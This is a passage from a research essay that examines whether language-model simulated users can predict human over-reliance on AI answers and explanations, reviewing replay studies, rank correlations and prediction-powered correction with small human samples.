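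It is also hard to compare how strongly people and models respond. Explanations lowered c by about 0.25 in the general-knowledge and exam experiments with people, and plain explanations lowered it by 0.39 on average for models in JUPE, but the tasks were different. JUPE's human participants checked a sample of the questions and rated how well the explanations read, but they didn't judge answers with and without explanations, so there is no human figure for the same material.

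The choice of model can change the conclusion even when the questions are identical. Plain explanations lowered c by 1.01 for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest judge in JUPE, and raised it by 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who used Qwen3-VL-2B as a stand-in for people would conclude that the explanations were powerful trust cues, while one who used Gemini 3.1 Pro would conclude that they made readers slightly more cautious.

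## Whether simulated users can predict human reliance

A simulated user only has to predict what people do, so it could be useful even if the underlying model isn't swayed by explanations as people are. Researchers might use one to estimate the size of an effect, such as how many more wrong answers people accept when the answers come with explanations. They might also use it just to rank options, such as by finding which of five explanations leads people to accept the fewest wrong answers.

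Ranking explanations by how often they lead people to accept wrong answers is easier than predicting the rates themselves. Suppose people accept 30%, 40% and 55% of wrong answers with three different explanations, and a model simulating them accepts 10%, 12% and 15%. The model ranks the explanations correctly, but its rates are far too low. A developer could use it to choose the safest of the three explanations, but not to determine whether that explanation is safe enough.

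### Predicting how often people rely

In October 2026, Wang and Hu tested both uses by replaying an experiment from *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). In the original, 50 people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening of an agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up.

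Wang and Hu gave the 90 published questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one version, the model wrote whether it would rely or look up. In the other, it chose between two letters, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the letter that meant "rely". The table shows average reliance over the five subjects, calculated from the rates in the paper. Mistral Small and Qwen 72B used the letter version. Phi-3.5 mini, a much smaller model, wrote its choices while playing eight users with different habits, such as checking answers or using chatbots often.

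| Agent's wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi-3.5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 86.7% | 42.9% | 35.1% | 81.9% |
| Fairly certain | 54.3% | 33.2% | 22.4% | 79.2% |
| Unsure | 9.4% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 35.0% |

In the version with letters, Mistral Small came closest to people's reliance rates but still missed them by 22.5 percentage points on average across the 15 combinations of wording and subject. Going from unsure to certain wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32, an error of 45.5 points. Qwen 72B did slightly better on the effect of wording (42.5 points off) but worse on the reliance rates (30.9 points off).

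All three models in the table put the wordings in the right order. That is a modest achievement, since it is easy to guess that people rely more on an agent that sounds certain. Predicting the effect of the question's subject is harder, because people's reliance differed by at most about 10 points between any two subjects with the same wording. Mistral Small's predictions of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the study with 50 new people would be off by about 3.5 points.

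The human data are also too noisy to test the ranking of subjects properly. Only eight of the 30 comparisons between two subjects with the same wording show a clear difference in people's reliance rates, and all eight compare mathematics or algebra with philosophy, religion or law. Qwen 7B got seven of the eight right and Mistral Small got four, but most models that happen to rely more on answers about mathematics would do as well as Qwen 7B.

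The prompt mattered about as much as the model. Adding user descriptions cut Phi-3.5 mini's error on the human reliance rates from 37.8 points to 20.0, below Mistral Small's, but raised its error on differences between subjects from 10.3 points to 17.2. When the models answered with letters, swapping which letter meant "rely" moved their rates by 4 to 8 points on average, as much as many of the human differences between subjects.

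These results come from one human study. Wang and Hu had only its average rates and had to guess which questions had appeared with which wording. They tested no frontier models, so a stronger model might do better. The experiment also included no explanations, and because people never saw a complete answer, it can't show whether they relied on right or wrong answers.

The closest thing to a trust cue in the original research is a greeting, which is not evidence that the answer is right. In a separate experiment with 50 other people, opening with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 2.9%. When Wang and Hu added the same greeting to their prompts, it raised reliance by 0 to 9.2 points, depending on the model. They couldn't score the models on the greeting's effect because the questions from the human experiment are not public.

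### Ranking explanations

A month later, Kenny and colleagues reported better results for ranking. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and checked whether the conditions came out in the same order for models as for people.

| Task in the human study | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Rate how likely you are to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
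| Learn a rule from examples and apply it to new cases | 0.71 |
| Predict people's incomes with an AI's help | 0.67 |
| Choose training data to improve a classifier | 0.57 |
| Rate your willingness to make changes after a refused loan | 0.51 |
| All five | 0.65 |

The figure for loans shows that models were less willing to make bigger changes, as people had been. Unlike the other figures, it doesn't compare the models' ratings with human ratings of the same plans. The average without it is 0.68.

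Individual models scored from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61, so choosing the most capable model wouldn't have given the best match.

Kenny and colleagues also explain how a model can get the order right when its numbers are wrong. For each condition, take the model's average result minus the human average and call this the model's error. The order of two conditions, A and B, is sure to survive if

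|error in A − error in B| < |human result in A − human result in B|.

An error that is the same in both conditions doesn't affect the difference between them. In the human study of income predictions, people were right 71.1% of the time with one kind of explanation and 60.6% with another, a gap of 10.5 points. A model that is 20 points too accurate with the first kind and 15 points too accurate with the second keeps the order (91.1% and 75.6%), because its errors differ by only 5 points. If the errors are 5 and 20 points, they differ by 15 and the order reverses (76.1% and 80.6%). Errors that differ by more than 10.5 points can also keep the order if they widen the human gap instead of shrinking it.

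Large differences between conditions in the human results should therefore be easier to reproduce. Kenny and colleagues checked this on 26 pairs of conditions and found that more models ordered a pair correctly when the human difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54).

The same condition shows why trust cues are difficult for simulated users. Suppose an empty reason raises people's acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 50%, while a model accepts 30% either way. The model's errors are then −10 and −20 points. The 10-point difference between them equals the human gap, so the model ranks the two conditions as equal. If the empty reason makes the model slightly stricter, as the vacuous paragraph did in JUPE, the model ranks them in the wrong order. A model that ranks informative explanations well can still fail here, because its error changes when an empty reason makes people defer more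 but doesn't affect the model that way.

### What the reliance score leaves out

The 0.67 for reliance comes from a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Thirteen of its 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 16 profiles alone and then the same profiles with an AI's predictions, ten of which were right. For half the profiles, a bar chart showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, participants saw two similar people, with their true incomes and the AI's predictions for them.

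People were right 61.1% of the time when working alone, 60.6% with the bar charts and 71.1% with the similar people. Kenny and colleagues reconstructed the task, told each model to act as a participant, and ranked the same three conditions by the model's total accuracy.

A correlation over three conditions is a coarse measure, because without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of all random orderings score 0.5 or more. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine scored 0.5 by swapping two neighbouring conditions. Swapping the bar charts and no AI hardly matters, because people's accuracy differed by half a point, which could easily be chance. Swapping no AI and the similar people would miss the study's main finding but get the same score.

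Total accuracy also obscures the effect of the bar charts. The paper by Chen and colleagues breaks down every decision by whether the AI was right, so we can calculate how often people accepted correct and incorrect AI predictions. In the first row of the table, people hadn't yet seen the AI's predictions, so "acceptance" there means only that their own answers matched the AI's.

| Condition | Accuracy | Accepts right predictions | Accepts wrong predictions | d′ | c |
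| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 61.1% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 0.39 | −0.42 |
| Prediction and bar chart | 60.6% | 86.2% | 82.1% | 0.17 | −1.00 |
| Prediction and similar people | 71.1% | 90.8% | 61.5% | 1.03 | −0.81 |

With the bar charts, people agreed with 82% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with the 59% that matched their own earlier answers. They also agreed with more of the correct predictions, and the two changes cancelled out in total accuracy. A simulated user could therefore match the human ranking perfectly without reproducing any of the increase in over-reliance.

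The human data include only 39 judgments of wrong predictions for each kind of explanation, and the drop in accuracy on those predictions was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In the study's other task, where people guessed professions from biographies, the same drop was clearer (p < 0.01). Kenny and colleagues also ran that task but left it out of their main analysis because the models already did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy.

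Neither the human study nor the replay had a condition with the AI's prediction but no explanation. People might have accepted just as many wrong predictions without the bar charts. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with their control measure the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. They also plot the models' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong predictions. Those rates could be compared with the human ones, but the correlation of 0.67 uses only overall accuracy.

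The film task comes closer to measuring how willing people are to accept a recommendation. On a seven-point scale, people's average likelihood of seeing the film was 4.93 with no explanation and ranged from 3.94 to 5.25 with different explanations, so at least one explanation made people less willing to see it. The models matched the order of these averages better than they matched the results of any other study. This is encouraging for predicting persuasion, but the task had no right or wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether a model predicts over-reliance.

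### Other comparisons with people

The earlier *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study with seven models as the participants and had mixed results. The study used explanations that stated the cause of an app's decision and explanations that described what would have changed it. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. They did best when predicting the app's decision and worst when rating their own confidence. As in the reliance task above, the score didn't depend on whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

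In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people and models played customers asking the same AI agent for help with online orders. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On a smaller set of tasks, success with simulated customers differed from success with Americans by an average of 15.1 points. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated user that is acceptable for one audience may be much less accurate for another. The simulations also made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy, and errors that vary by task can reverse a ranking.

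*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people and found that the models were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would have objected, and they rated the agent higher than people did. A simulated reader with this habit would accept too many wrong answers. But Mistral Small and Qwen 72B relied too little on agents that sounded certain, so researchers can't assume that simulated users are too trusting and adjust for it.

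Models can also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on placebic explanations, where it is still uncertain whether people respond at all. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simulations useful for exploring ideas and choosing designs, but not for confirming a hypothesis unless researchers correct the results with human data.

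### Correcting a model with a small human sample

The correction is simple. The model responds to a large number of cases, and people respond to a random sample of them. The average difference between people and the model on that sample shows how far off the model is, and researchers add it to the model's overall average:

corrected estimate = model's average on all cases + (people's average − model's average) on the sampled cases.

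*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this idea for many kinds of estimate and shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it to experiments, treating human responses as the gold standard and the model's predictions as extra data that may be informative.

A hypothetical study has 5,000 wrong answers, each with and without an explanation. A simulated user gives its probability of accepting each version of each answer. One group of people judges 400 randomly chosen answers with explanations, and another group judges 400 without.

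| | With explanation | Without explanation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, all 5,000 answers | 35% | 33% | 2 points |
| Model, the 400 sampled answers | 36% | 34% | 2 points |
| People, the 400 sampled answers | 52% | 43% | 9 points |
| Corrected estimate | 51% | 42% | 9 points |

When explanations were shown, people's acceptance rate on the sampled answers was 16 points higher than the model's, so the corrected estimate is 35 + 16 = 51%. Without explanations, the correction is 9 points, so the estimate is 33 + 9 = 42%. The correction raises the estimated effect of explanations from 2 points to 9.

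The standard error of each corrected estimate is

√(s²ₘ ÷ N + s²ₕ₋ₘ ÷ n),

where N is the number of answers the model judged and n is the number people judged. The term sₘ is the standard deviation of the model's probabilities, and sₕ₋ₘ is that of the difference between each person's decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the model's probability. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the standard error is √(0.09 ÷ 5,000 + 0.16 ÷ 400), or about 2.0 percentage points. Using only the 400 human judgments gives 2.5 points, and it would take about 600 of them to match the corrected estimate. For the difference between the two conditions, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.9.

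Almost all of the remaining error comes from the human sample, so simulating another 50,000 answers would barely help. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts which answers people will accept. The example implies a correlation of 0.6 between the model's probabilities and people's decisions. At 0.3, sₕ₋ₘ would be 0.5 and using the model would not reduce the number of people needed. Refined versions of the method give a weak model less weight, but even with unlimited simulations they reduce that number by only the square of the correlation, which is 9% at 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7. A constant error in the model's probabilities does not affect the result, since the correction removes it.

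Two people often make different decisions about the same answer, so high correlations may be hard to get, and Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may therefore be modest. Studies still need people even when the model is good. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, work out how to spend $5,000 if a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Their simulated predictions correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which is optimistic. The best plan still includes 970 people, compared with 1,000 without a model, but its standard error is about 28% smaller at the same total cost.

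Researchers also need human data from each condition they correct. If researchers in the example had sampled people's judgments only of answers without explanations, they would have added 9 points to both of the model's averages. The estimated effect would have stayed at 2 points, missing most of the trust cue. Similarly, human data on plain explanations can't correct a model's predictions for persuasive ones, so each new style needs its own human sample.

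### The smallest test that would reveal a trust cue

Such a test needs both right and wrong answers, and readers who can accept or reject each one. It also needs at least three groups, one that sees answers alone, one that sees placebic explanations and one that sees the explanations under test. Researchers should report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, since total accuracy can hide a rise in over-reliance, as it did with the bar charts.

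The placebic text should endorse the answer and be about as long as the real explanations, as suggested earlier for the general-knowledge experiment, so that researchers can separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. They also need the group that sees answers alone to tell whether both kinds of explanation made people less careful.

Developers could first give the same test to simulated users to discard weak candidates cheaply. Before trusting the results, they should check that the simulated users reproduce both acceptance rates from an existing human experiment, such as Kim and colleagues' experiment on general knowledge. None of the replays described here scored models this way.

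People still have to judge the explanations that do best in simulation. If a developer screens 50 explanations and keeps the three with the best simulated results, those three probably scored highest partly because of errors in the simulation. Training explanations on simulated responses makes this worse, because it can produce explanations that score well by triggering those errors.

The human part need not be expensive. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people accept takes about 385 judgments of wrong answers per group. If each person judges four right and four wrong answers, three groups need about 290 people in total, or about 380 if judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. At the $3.75 that Kim and colleagues paid for eight questions, 380 people would cost about $1,400. Each further finalist would need another group, which would add about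 $475.
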